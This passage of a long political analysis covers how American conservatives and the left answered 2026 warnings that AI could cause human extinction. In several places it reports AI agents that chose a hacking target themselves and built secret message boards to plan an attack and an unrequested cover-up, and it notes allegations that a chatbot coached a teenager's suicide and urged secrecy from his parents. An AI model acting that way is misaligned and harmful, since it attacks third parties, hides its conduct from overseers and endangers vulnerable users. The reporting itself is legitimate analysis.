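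Sacks's test relies on reasoning that he rejects when it applies to countries. He thinks America can't slow down alone because China would overtake it. A company that slows down alone also risks losing its customers and best engineers to competitors that carry on. Sacks can answer that OpenAI and Anthropic are far enough ahead to set the pace between them, and that argument has some merit. But they would have to trust each other, other companies could catch up, and competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. If a laboratory refuses to stop alone, his test can't show whether it is scheming to shut out rivals or is just afraid of them.

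The industry also hasn't behaved much like a cartel. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) records that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a super PAC network that says regulation entrenches incumbents, while Anthropic paid for a rival network that wants binding rules. The charge of regulatory capture fits a license for every AI developer, which would crush start-ups, much better than it fits tests for only the most powerful models, which would fall mainly on the companies now asking for them.

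Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval regime, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He told CBS News that the alarm over AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Under liability law, a company has to pay the people its product injures, so it has a reason to prevent injuries without a regulator's orders. That could work well for a hacked bank, but it works badly when the damage exceeds everything the company owns, because the company cannot pay. It also does nothing about extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

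### The power to license and the power to censor

The liberty argument is about what officials would do with control over AI. On a podcast released on 7 November 2026, four days after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Sacks predicted that Congress would create a federal department of AI and require its approval for every frontier model, meaning the most capable systems. Regulators would then attach conditions to their approval, and before long these would cover "disinformation and misinformation and dissonant thought", much as officials pressed social media companies to remove posts during the Covid-19 pandemic. He said the result would be "a surveillance and censorship state that's turbocharged by superintelligence", according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026).

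This fear predates the alarm of 2026. In Paris, Vance said that keeping predators away from children online was different from keeping adults from an opinion "that the government thinks is misinformation". Conservatives also suspect AI companies of building left-wing views into their models, and they call such models "woke AI". The phrase spread in early 2024, after Google's image generator drew America's founders as people of several races.

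Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat who beat Mike Rogers in Michigan's Senate race, campaigned for a agency like the one Sacks warns about, with the power to inspect laboratories, block releases and order shutdowns. His plan is about safety, and a careful law could limit such an agency to dangers that engineers can test for, such as a model's ability to hack a power grid or help someone make a virus. But "safety" can be interpreted broadly, and powers often outlast their original purpose, so any licensing bill should address this worry in its text.

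It would be more convincing if the administration had been reluctant to use similar powers. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his standards of ideological neutrality. The resulting "unbiased AI" purchasing rules remain in force after the midterms, according to Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026). A condition on government purchases is much weaker than a ban, since a company can decline the contract, but it still requires officials to judge whether a chatbot's opinions are acceptable.

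The administration went further in June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national-security grounds. The company couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it cut off access for everyone. It says it was given about 90 minutes' warning and no specific reasons. Sacks made the administration's case the next day, writing that "the ball is in Anthropic's court".

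So the executive branch could already take a model away from the public without a licensing law. The Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. It would let the government block unsafe models, but companies could challenge the decision in federal court. Anyone who fears arbitrary control of AI might reasonably prefer the bill to a directive with 90 minutes' notice.

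### From the party platform to the White House accord

Republicans turned these arguments into policy over about two years. President Biden's October 2023 order required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government (Defense One, 2024). In its July 2024 platform, the Republican Party promised to repeal this "dangerous" order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". The party would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The platform did not mention extinction or loss of control.

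Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office. Three weeks later in Paris, Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. The Spectator's *Read* highlighted his line that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He added that this didn't mean all safety concerns "go out the window". Hodges (2025) includes that caveat in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, but many accounts of the speech leave it out.

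The administration's action plan, *Winning the Race*, followed in July 2025. It called for fewer rules and faster construction of data centers, but also for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, government testing of frontier models for national-security risks, and stricter enforcement of limits on chip exports. The plan supported addressing dangers as long as doing so did not slow development. Later orders followed the same pattern. One, in December 2025, moved against state AI laws, and another, in June 2026, directed officials to develop a voluntary framework with the leading companies.

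After the warnings of September 2026, Trump at first posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*. Two weeks later, he signed an accord on safeguards.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, and a company that breaks it risks embarrassment at most. In signing it, Trump conceded that companies should not be the only judges of their own safety, which he had not done two weeks before. But the accord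 gives a company that wants to slow down no assurance that its competitors will do the same.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. The new term covers today's chatbots, so it means something quite different from the "superintelligence" in warnings about extinction. The government's AI Safety Institute, which had already dropped "safety" from its name, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

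On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Clayton. He wrote in a post that the companies had "confirmed their responsibilities to the American People" and that the force would make sure America "continues to lead the World", as quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Its leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. It will consult consumers, religious organizations and AI companies, among others, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

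Clayton has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do about them. Under its charter, the force must also review how companies report hacks and other incidents, and propose how the government could respond better under its existing authorities. The reference to existing authorities suggests that the White House does not expect to ask Congress for a new regulator.

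### Republicans without a firm view

The American Conservative puts the "overwhelming majority" of elected Republicans in a middle camp between accelerationists and alarmists. It describes their outlook as roughly that of the Chamber of Commerce, in favor of business and growth, against regulation, and mildly worried about technology's ill effects. The magazine says some, including Cruz, have thought hard about the trade-offs, while many others just know or care little about AI policy.

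This camp usually votes with the technology right and gives the skeptics small concessions. On data centers, for example, many of its members want the companies to pay more for their electricity but will not back tighter restrictions on building. Even legislators who are undecided about AI have settled views on regulation and China, and the technology right's argument fits both.

Johnson talks much like a member of this camp, but his position is less definite than his line about China suggests. On NBC in September he said he would recall the House and hold a vote on AI rules "if we had the solution", and he proposed a summit of the president, congressional leaders and the heads of the AI laboratories. Cruz is harder to place. In 2025 he introduced a bill to let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules, and a year later he was negotiating over a power to block unsafe models. In the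 House, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, joined the Democrat Ted Lieu in sponsoring an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the homeland security secretary order AI products shut down.

The midterms gave such members new reasons to change position. Miller and Morris, in *الولايات المتحدة تنقلب على أباطرة وادي السيليكون*, the Arabic version of a Financial Times article, report that the Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser wants the party to send its technology allies back to Silicon Valley and distance itself from Sacks, Musk and Huang. Amy Kremer, a pro-Trump activist, complained that Republicans had gambled on AI money and ignored their voters. Sean Spicer, Trump's first White House press secretary, argues more mildly in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (Spicer, 2026) that the party lost ground on AI safety and should win it back by writing Trump's accord into law.

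Spicer's proposal would keep Trump's name on the policy but drop its main feature, voluntary compliance. It would also face Sacks's objections to any federal oversight. The administration has so far opposed binding safety mandates, and National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that the president's veto and the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate will block any AI law that lacks Republican support. Clayton's report is due around the start of February 2027, a few weeks after Democrats take control of both houses.

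## The view that such machines should not be built: the populist and religious right

Sacks and Clayton want America to build superintelligence before China does, but other conservatives don't want anyone to build it. In October 2025 Steve Bannon, a former White House adviser to Trump who now hosts the *War Room* podcast, signed a call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The broadcaster Glenn Beck also signed, as did Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and one of Trump's earliest supporters. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported building it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists Prince Harry and five Nobel laureates among the other signatories. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit critical of the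 large AI companies, organized the statement and also funds Transformer's publisher.

A conservative could sign because he expects superintelligence to kill everyone, or because he thinks it would be an idol, put his neighbors out of work, or leave a few billionaires running the country.

### A rival to man

The religious argument starts from Genesis, in which God makes people in his own image and gives them dominion over the earth. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit that wants a cautious approach to AI. He told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that the central issue for the right is "man's place in the cosmos", and that many evangelicals believe "we are not to be superseded by anything else".

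Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, called building superintelligence "among the most blasphemous endeavors that one could embark upon". He objects that engineers first copy the human mind and then try to make something greater, "a de facto God". He is accusing the builders of claiming a power that belongs to God. Idolatry is a different sin, which users would commit by turning to the machine for guidance or salvation. Blaze Media's magazine divides the fight over AI into a material side and a spiritual one, and puts the question of whether people are creating a god on the spiritual side.

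These objections don't depend on the machine being dangerous. An obedient superintelligence that cured cancer would still offend Allen. Faith may even make extinction seem less likely, since a Christian can believe that God, not a machine, will decide when history ends.

Believers also draw different policies from the same verses. In May 2025 a group of ministers wrote to the White House that they wanted to see AI "accelerating responsibly", not slowing down. After the 2026 midterms, Vice President Vance told students at Samford University in Alabama that God gave dominion to man, "Not a machine". He said superintelligence "will be just fine" if people stay in control of it, and his main worry was censorship, according to The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address*. Vance and Allen agree that people ought to be in charge but disagree about whether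 they will be, and they can't resolve that disagreement by reading Genesis.

### The Pope's letter

Pope Leo XIV addressed Catholics on the subject at much greater length in May 2026 in his first encyclical, a formal teaching letter, *Magnifica humanitas*. He signed it 135 years to the day after Leo XIII's *Rerum novarum*, the Church's response to industrial labor. In *Pope Leo’s Message in ‘Magnifica Humanitas’*, Richards (2026) praised the Pope for holding that technology is not "inherently evil" but is "never neutral", because it takes on the character of the people who make, fund and use it. The American Conservative reported that religious critics of AI on the right received the letter well.

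Catholic readers mostly did not take the Pope's letter as a warning about extinction. Crisis Magazine's *The Pope Against Technocracy* takes that fear seriously, and borrows Elon Musk's phrase "summoning the demon" for the attempt to build a superintelligence. But it says the Pope is more immediately concerned about companies, governments and a few experts reorganizing society around efficiency, so that human life counts for less. Genealogies of Modernity's *Pathways, May 2026* (2026) recommends a First Things essay by Joshua Hochschild, who thinks the letter uses AI as an occasion to discuss something larger. The Catholic Herald (2026) surveyed the reactions and concluded that the letter is really about labor, alienation, dependency and power.

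Some conservatives wanted the encyclical to go further. Engels's review, *Magnifica Humanitas: The Encyclical That Almost Said No*, calls the letter brave and necessary but finds the Church "flinching at the question that matters most". Others liked the encyclical because it avoided talk of doomsday. CSIS's *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI* contrasts the Vatican favorably with policymakers "obsessing over science fiction", by which the writer means existential risk. A Catholic who cites the encyclical in favor of strict limits on AI may therefore agree with Trump about whether AI could end humanity.

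### Lost factories and new lords

Bannon fears what he calls "technofeudalism", a society in which wealthy technology companies use AI to subjugate ordinary Americans. The future he imagines may be worse than feudalism, because medieval lords needed serfs to work the land, whereas the owners of machines that can do every job would not need anyone's labor. Workers could not usefully strike, so they would have little to bargain with.

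This view draws on the memory of American factory losses from the 1980s to the 2000s. People across the country were told that trade would eventually make everyone richer, but many towns never recovered. When people who doubt that AI could end humanity cite past panics that proved unfounded, populists can answer that many past reassurances were wrong too.

Josh Hawley, the Republican senator from Missouri, makes the populist case most fully. In *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (2026), he grants that automation may create new jobs but calls this "cold comfort" to people who can't follow investment to another industry or state. He rejects a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as a remedy, writing, "Pay a man to do nothing, and you have not solved his problem." He argues that work is a calling, and that a man who loses it loses his standing as well as his wages.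 He opens with Festus, a Missouri river city whose council approved a $6 billion data center after hundreds of residents had packed a school gymnasium to question it. A few weeks later, voters voted out every council member up for reelection.

In much of this, Hawley is arguing with his own party. In *The American Covenant's Answer to AI*, Hawley (2026) traces the country to a promise that Puritan settlers made aboard the ship *Arbella* in 1630. He denies that Americans got rich by leaving everything to the market, and cites Lincoln's grants of free land to settlers as a counterexample. At a dinner in June 2026, he told Republicans that they could be "the party of the boardroom" or "the party of the covenant" (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala*, 2026).

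People who predict mass unemployment assume that AI will work as its makers intend, while those who predict extinction assume that it will not. But a worker who expects machines to outperform people at everything has already accepted a premise that many skeptics of extinction reject, so the economic fear can make extinction easier to believe.

### What cannot be restored

Traditionalists worry about customs and institutions that nobody designed and nobody could rebuild on demand. Compact's *the ai apocalypse is already here* argues that AI would do moral and cultural harm even if someone could guarantee its safety, which the article considers unlikely. The writer thinks human-like chatbots already threaten the work ethic, personal responsibility and ordinary moral standards. He finds it odd that conservatives have been so "muted" about this, and suspects that Americans' cult of the new is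 a large part of the reason.

The argument for this caution is that a later generation could lift a mistaken ban on superintelligence, though perhaps with difficulty, whereas the mistake of building it may be impossible to undo. On this view, the builders should have to prove that it is safe, as the statement that Bannon signed requires. Skeptics of extinction think the people giving the warnings should have to prove their case.

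Delay also causes permanent losses, because people will die of diseases that AI might have cured. A traditionalist can reply that those deaths, though terrible, leave a society that can carry on, while extinction does not. That reply seems right to me if the risk of extinction is substantial, but it needs some threshold, because a rule against every irreversible change would have stopped the printing press and the railroad, along with much of what conservatives now want to conserve.

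Hawley draws a different lesson from the same tradition. He cites *The Abolition of Man*, in which C.S. Lewis warned that the conquest of nature ends with some men conquering others. Hawley calls this "the final stake". The villains in his account are people in Silicon Valley who use AI as their instrument.

### The child's bedroom

Hawley has said that "the most dangerous frontier" of AI is "your child's bedroom". He invited the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, to speak to a Senate subcommittee. They are suing OpenAI for wrongful death and allege that ChatGPT coached their son in carrying out his plans and encouraged him to hide them from his parents. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and a former school counselor, told Woolf that "we don't beta-test on our kids".

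Conservative policy groups have taken up this argument. The America First Policy Institute wants age checks, parental oversight of AI companions and stronger antitrust enforcement. Brad Littlejohn, who advises the socially conservative Alliance for a Better Future, compared AI to a runaway train in an interview with The American Conservative. He said that even its builders "can't tell us where this is going", but that it is already harming children, workers and communities. The Institute for Family Studies has endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as have the Congress of Christian Leaders and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions.

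The argument about harm to children doesn't depend on a forecast, and grieving parents make it, which gives it a political force that no estimate of extinction has. But it supports much smaller remedies, such as age checks, which would do nothing to restrain a superintelligence. Still, a company that can't keep a chatbot from encouraging a teenager's suicide has given the public little reason to trust it with something far more powerful.

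### Geoffrey Miller's appeal to national conservatives

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor who describes himself as a conservative, a patriot and a parent, has tried as hard as almost anyone to persuade the right that AI could cause human extinction. In September 2025 he spoke at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, an annual gathering of the nationalist right that drew about 1,200 people that year. He posted the speech, "Artificial Superintelligence would ruin everything", online in *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (geoffreymiller, 2025). By "everything" he meant survival, education, work, marriage and religion.

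Miller began with survival and spent only a few minutes on it. He explained that nobody can inspect modern AI as engineers inspect ordinary software, since reading a large model's trillion or so internal numbers aloud would take about 130,000 years. He said that most AI safety experts put the chance of doom at 20% or more, and that many, himself included, put it well above 50%. He said humanity was playing Russian roulette, and the experts were "just arguing about whether there would be one round, or five rounds".

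One round in six chambers is a chance of about 17%. The mean answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was close to that, at 16.2%, but the median was 5%. Miller also claimed that people who know more about AI give higher estimates. Safety experts are a poor test of this claim, because people who already fear extinction are more likely to make a career of trying to prevent it.

He then did something shrewd. Since many people seem "weirdly unconcerned" about extinction, he said, he would spend the rest of the talk on what happens if humanity survives. Each of the remaining arguments appeals to something his audience already cared about:

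- **Education.** A superintelligent tutor would know everything, and its makers would choose its values. Miller expected those to be "leftist, secular, globalist, transhumanist", which would give the industry control over what future generations believe.
- **Work.** He compared AI systems to immigrants who take jobs, never assimilate and multiply without limit, and asked why an administration so keen on physical borders neglected digital ones. Companies promise to fund a welfare state for the unemployed, at perhaps $20 trillion a year, but nobody can hold them to that for generations.
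- **Marriage.** Young people who had grown used to a perfect artificial partner might find no human being worth marrying. Miller advises a matchmaking start-up that uses AI, and he has no objection to narrow systems like that one.
- **Religion.** The builders have "a god-shaped hole in their souls", he said, and are filling it with a god made of sand, the raw material of silicon chips.

Miller warns his listeners of two bad futures. Either companies lose control of a superintelligence and everyone may die, or they keep control and rule over everyone else. His warnings about extinction and the indoctrination of children seem contradictory at first, because companies can't indoctrinate children with a superintelligence they can't control, but the two warnings belong to different futures. A listener who thinks extinction is nonsense can still worry about the second. The weakness of this approach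 is that he can become hostile to AI without changing his mind about extinction.

Miller wants treaties to enforce a worldwide halt to superintelligence. He also wants a campaign of moral stigma that treats the developers as "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith". He answers concerns about China by saying that it and the United States are "racing off a cliff", and that neither will be tempted to cheat once both see this.

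That depends on how likely they think the cliff is. Suppose a government values dominating the world at a tenth of what it would lose through extinction, and let *p* be the chance that a superintelligence kills everyone. Building one in secret then looks worthwhile if

0.1(1 − *p*) > *p*,

which is true whenever *p* is below about 9%. A government that shared Miller's estimate would stop without any treaty. One that shared the median researcher's 5% would be tempted to cheat, so the treaty would need inspectors.

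Miller reports that the talk went over well, with good questions, many conversations and interest from conservative media, including an interview with Joe Allen. But he didn't survey the listeners, and he doesn't indicate how many came to believe that AI could end humanity. Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who share his fear. Kaj Sotala, replying on the forum LessWrong, said he had hoped for common ground but found a talk "demonizing anyone associated with building AI", including much of the AI safety community. He expected it to make listeners discount the people who had studied the problem most. Miller answered that regulation and treaties aren't enough without stigma, and that technical safety work is often "safety-washing" for AI companies.

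### Bannon and Sanders on one stage

A year later the Future of Life Institute tried to build a broader alliance. On 15 September 2026, the day after Trump called the danger a hoax, nearly 300 people came to its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The National's *Bernie Sanders and former Trump adviser to join AI event in Washington* (2026) lists the Archbishop of San Francisco, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn and the heads of two union organizations among those due to take part. Parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots also attended.

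Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, warned that AI could surpass human intelligence and escape human control. He promised a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and urged Trump to negotiate a pause with Xi Jinping. Bannon, who spoke next, said, "We're not doomers, but we aren't gonna give these guys carte blanche", according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). In language Sanders could also have used, he told the audience that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs".

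Bannon and Sanders disagreed over China. Bannon wanted to remove all Chinese nationals from American laboratories and to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party before any domestic regulation (Curi 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). It is hard to see how Trump could do that and also get the treaty Sanders wants. Yet Bannon's plan addresses the argument that America can't slow down because China would overtake it. If cutting off chips and know-how held China back for years, America could slow down without Beijing's agreement and still stay ahead.

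Chip Roy, a Republican congressman from Texas, spoke mainly about unemployment. "I believe the dignity of work matters", he said, adding that God gave people dominion and that they are not meant to be "tools for data collection and AI apps" (The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026)). Greg Casar, the Democrat from the neighboring district, wanted to ban systems "too powerful for humans to control". Both men could endorse the institute's 33 principles, under which humans must remain in charge and companies must answer for the effects of their technology. Such broad principles help attract a large audience, but agreement with them is little evidence of how many attendees expect AI to kill them.

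### Does distrust of the companies mean belief in the danger?

At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley said he did not know whether AI threatens humanity's existence. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he wanted to hold companies responsible for the damage they cause, and complained that they predict the end of the world while refusing any blame for it. To him the warnings sounded like an excuse, because a company that says no one can control its product is also denying fault.

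The difference affects policy. Amodei's plan requires companies to agree on limits, which antitrust law may forbid. Hawley rejected an exemption, saying "no, no, no", because he expects the companies to use it to collude. Someone who thought extinction likely might accept some collusion to slow AI development. Hawley proposes making companies liable when they design agents recklessly, which would encourage care but would not stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

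Other Republicans distrust the companies so much that they disbelieve the warnings. In *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), a report from Capitol Hill by the left-leaning site Raw Story, Republican lawmakers dismiss predictions of apocalypse as a money grab. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) cites a count by the news channel MS NOW of more than a dozen Republicans who took AI's risks seriously despite Trump's "hoax" post. Both reports can be true, because "risks" can mean job losses or hacked banks.

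Miller is unusual among the better-known figures in that he estimates the probability of extinction and ranks it first among his concerns. Bannon signed the call for a ban but rejects the label "doomer". The American Conservative also places the Republican governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah in this camp. It describes the camp as worried about workers, families, local communities and the power of a tiny elite, and does not list extinction among these worries. Hostility to AI companies is therefore poor evidence that someone believes in extinction risk, though it makes some conservatives willing to support the same bans as people who do.

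### Strength in the party

In 2025 this wing showed that it could block legislation by helping to defeat a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, after Bannon and others pressed Blackburn's office to abandon a compromise. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, had voted for the House bill without knowing that it contained the moratorium. She then said she was "adamantly OPPOSED" to the moratorium because it violated states' rights, an objection unrelated to extinction.

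The populist and religious right has a much harder time getting its own rules passed. The White House favors rapid development, and most elected Republicans belong to the business-minded middle that usually sides with the technology right. In September 2025, on the day Hawley attacked Silicon Valley at the National Conservatism Conference, Trump hosted the technology chiefs down the street, with Meta's Mark Zuckerberg seated next to him, according to WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*. A year later, on the eve of the Pro-Human Assembly, Trump called Nvidia's Jensen Huang while Huang was appearing at a conference. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump told the audience that fear of AI must not get in the way of beating China.

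The populists have senior allies. In June, Hawley spoke to about 500 people at the gala of American Compass, a think tank with close ties to Vance and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. But Vance's speech at Samford shows that an ally can easily adopt the language of dominion without accepting the limits that go with it. At Hawley's September hearing, his Republican colleagues Joni Ernst and Rick Scott both stressed the need to keep up with China.

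Conservative writers attacked Hawley's liability plan too. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) compares it to making a carmaker pay when robbers use its car to get away. The comparison works when a criminal directs the AI, but it doesn't fit the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents chose the target themselves. RedState gave the bill little chance of passing in the Congress then sitting. Hawley's partner on the bill is Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, whose party takes control of the Senate in January 2027.

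## How Democrats and the left have responded

Murphy largely accepted Coxon's warning. He accused the AI companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first" and said that regulation could let the research continue without destroying anyone. Many people to his left thought the warning was advertising.

### Hype and distraction

Critics on the left had been making that complaint for years. Two of the best known are the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote a paper on the limits and risks of large language models. Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute over the paper. Bender later wrote *The AI Con* with the sociologist Alex Hanna. A KQED podcast on the book explains their view that "boosters", who promise wonders from AI, and "doomers", who expect it to kill everyone, are part of the same hype. By the summer of 2023 this view was common in the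 press too. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites many articles, including one called "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

The complaint is that warnings of extinction help AI companies by making their product look powerful, and also draw attention away from the harm AI already does through biased software, surveillance, lost jobs and the electricity that data centers use.

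Richard Seymour makes the first claim at length in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), published eight days after Coxon resigned. He calls the warnings "criti-hype", a term that Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. Seymour thinks Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, but that their belief still helps the industry. He argues that if a machine could end the world, it must be worth a huge share of society's money, and conscientious people should build it before malicious people do. This is a better argument than Sacks's charge of regulatory capture because it doesn't depend on a greedy motive, so it still holds even though Coxon gave up his shares.

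Like Hawley, some specialists hold the companies responsible for what their machines do. Niels Rogge, an engineer at Hugging Face, blamed the July break-in on poor human supervision and OpenAI's vast computing power. He was one of several experts who answered the warnings in the Guardian in October. Another, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward, said that AI is a tool and that people are responsible.

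Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* (2026) replies that nobody advertises a product by inviting the government to stop its sale. If the warnings were marketing, it says, they would be "a massive failure", since they had prompted calls for pauses just as both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Seymour could answer that investors have kept paying. Even if he is right about who benefits, that doesn't settle whether the warning is true.

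So Seymour also needs his second argument, that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat. In his view, researchers talk about a model's goals because that helps them predict its behavior, and then slip into treating those goals as real causes that can produce further goals, such as staying switched on. The warnings depend only on what a system does, as they did when Andreessen raised a similar objection, though Seymour is right that the slip is easy to make. According to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, the agents in July built secret message boards and used them to plan both the attack and a cover-up that nobody had asked for.

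### The left after the summer's incidents

That article shows how the incidents divided left-wing writers. The Nation compares the reports of hacking to cockroaches, because seeing one is reason to suspect an infestation. It tells readers to be afraid and calls for aggressive regulation.

Others were unmoved. *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay in the British magazine Prospect, complains that journalists had hardly questioned where the claims came from. It quotes Bender's objection to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", meaning that reporters treat people in the industry with awe and ignore outside critics or label them skeptics. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told the Guardian that the percentages are unscientific because nobody can prove or disprove them. That is a fair objection to a figure like Hubinger's 10%, but it applies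 equally to a claim that the chance is zero.

Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* takes a position between these. The writer had seen mostly left-leaning critics respond to Coxon with a reflexive "I don't buy it", which he thought fit their assumptions too easily. But he called extinction "a wildly unhelpful prism", even if the risk is real. He would rather people thought about an AI system seizing the electrical grid in the Pacific Northwest and locking everyone else out, because they can picture that and judge how likely it is.

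Wimbish and Dayen (2026) attacked the Democratic Party in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the left-wing magazine closest to the party's policy arguments. They said that Coxon had set off "mass panic", the worst setting for making policy. They see Amodei's plan for companies to coordinate as a cartel, and suspect that the companies want a slowdown because they are spending their investors' money so quickly. Sacks shares this suspicion, but he wants to prevent a new regulator, while Wimbish and Dayen want the government to use the laws it already has.

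### Do extinction stories crowd out other harms?

The distraction claim is partly about psychology, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested that part in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger. Others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. If extinction stories distract people, the first group should worry less about present harms than the others.

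Headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which already concerned them more. Emma Hoes said in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, but weaker evidence against the version that critics like Gebru care about most. A survey participant can be very worried about everything at once, but a Senate committee has a limited number of hearing days, and a foundation can't spend the same money on studying both superintelligence and biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, draws the same distinction and leaves open how extinction talk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention.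 To settle that, someone would have to compare budgets and hearings before and after the warnings spread.

According to Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, Gebru again made the institutional argument in a CNN interview in late 2026, saying that talk of future autonomous machines and rivalry with other countries draws attention away from discrimination and the concentration of power.

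Campaigners have a more practical reason to talk about harms other than extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern about AI more than messages about extinction did. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and can't easily connect human extinction with their own lives. The test came before the Hugging Face attack, which may have made loss of control easier to imagine, but Democratic politicians have mostly acted as if the result still holds.

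### The turn of September 2026

By one count, at least 22 elected leaders, most of them Democrats, responded to Coxon within a day by calling for AI legislation. They were a small minority, since Congress alone has about 260 Democrats, but others followed. Some lawmakers who rarely say much about AI also responded, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. Ted Lieu, who had signed the 2023 statement, called Coxon's post "exhibit number 739" for his kill-switch bill, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026).

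Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called his members to a meeting on 15 September to debate what to do about AI. Barack Obama was privately urging the party to make AI a top priority, according to Basu. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, wrote to Speaker Johnson asking him not to let the House recess until it passed bipartisan AI measures. TRT Haber's *ABD Temsilciler Meclisinde yapay zekaya ilişkin endişeler nedeniyle oturumların sürdürülmesi çağrısı* names two other Democrats who signed the letter.

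Not every Democrat believed the warning. The senior Democrat on one House committee, who spoke anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*).

Many Democrats also spoke of AI as something to take up in 2027, when they hoped to control Congress. This was partly realistic, since Republicans ran the House and it had only a few working days left before the election. But in June, House Democrats had signaled that they would strongly oppose a federal AI bill because they were reluctant to give Republicans a win before the midterms, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Someone who thought AI might kill everyone by 2030 would see great risk in opposing a bill for that reason.

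### From a ban to a committee

The most drastic proposal came before Coxon's post. On 3 September, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that they cited the summer's hacking incidents as justification. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be forcibly dissolved.

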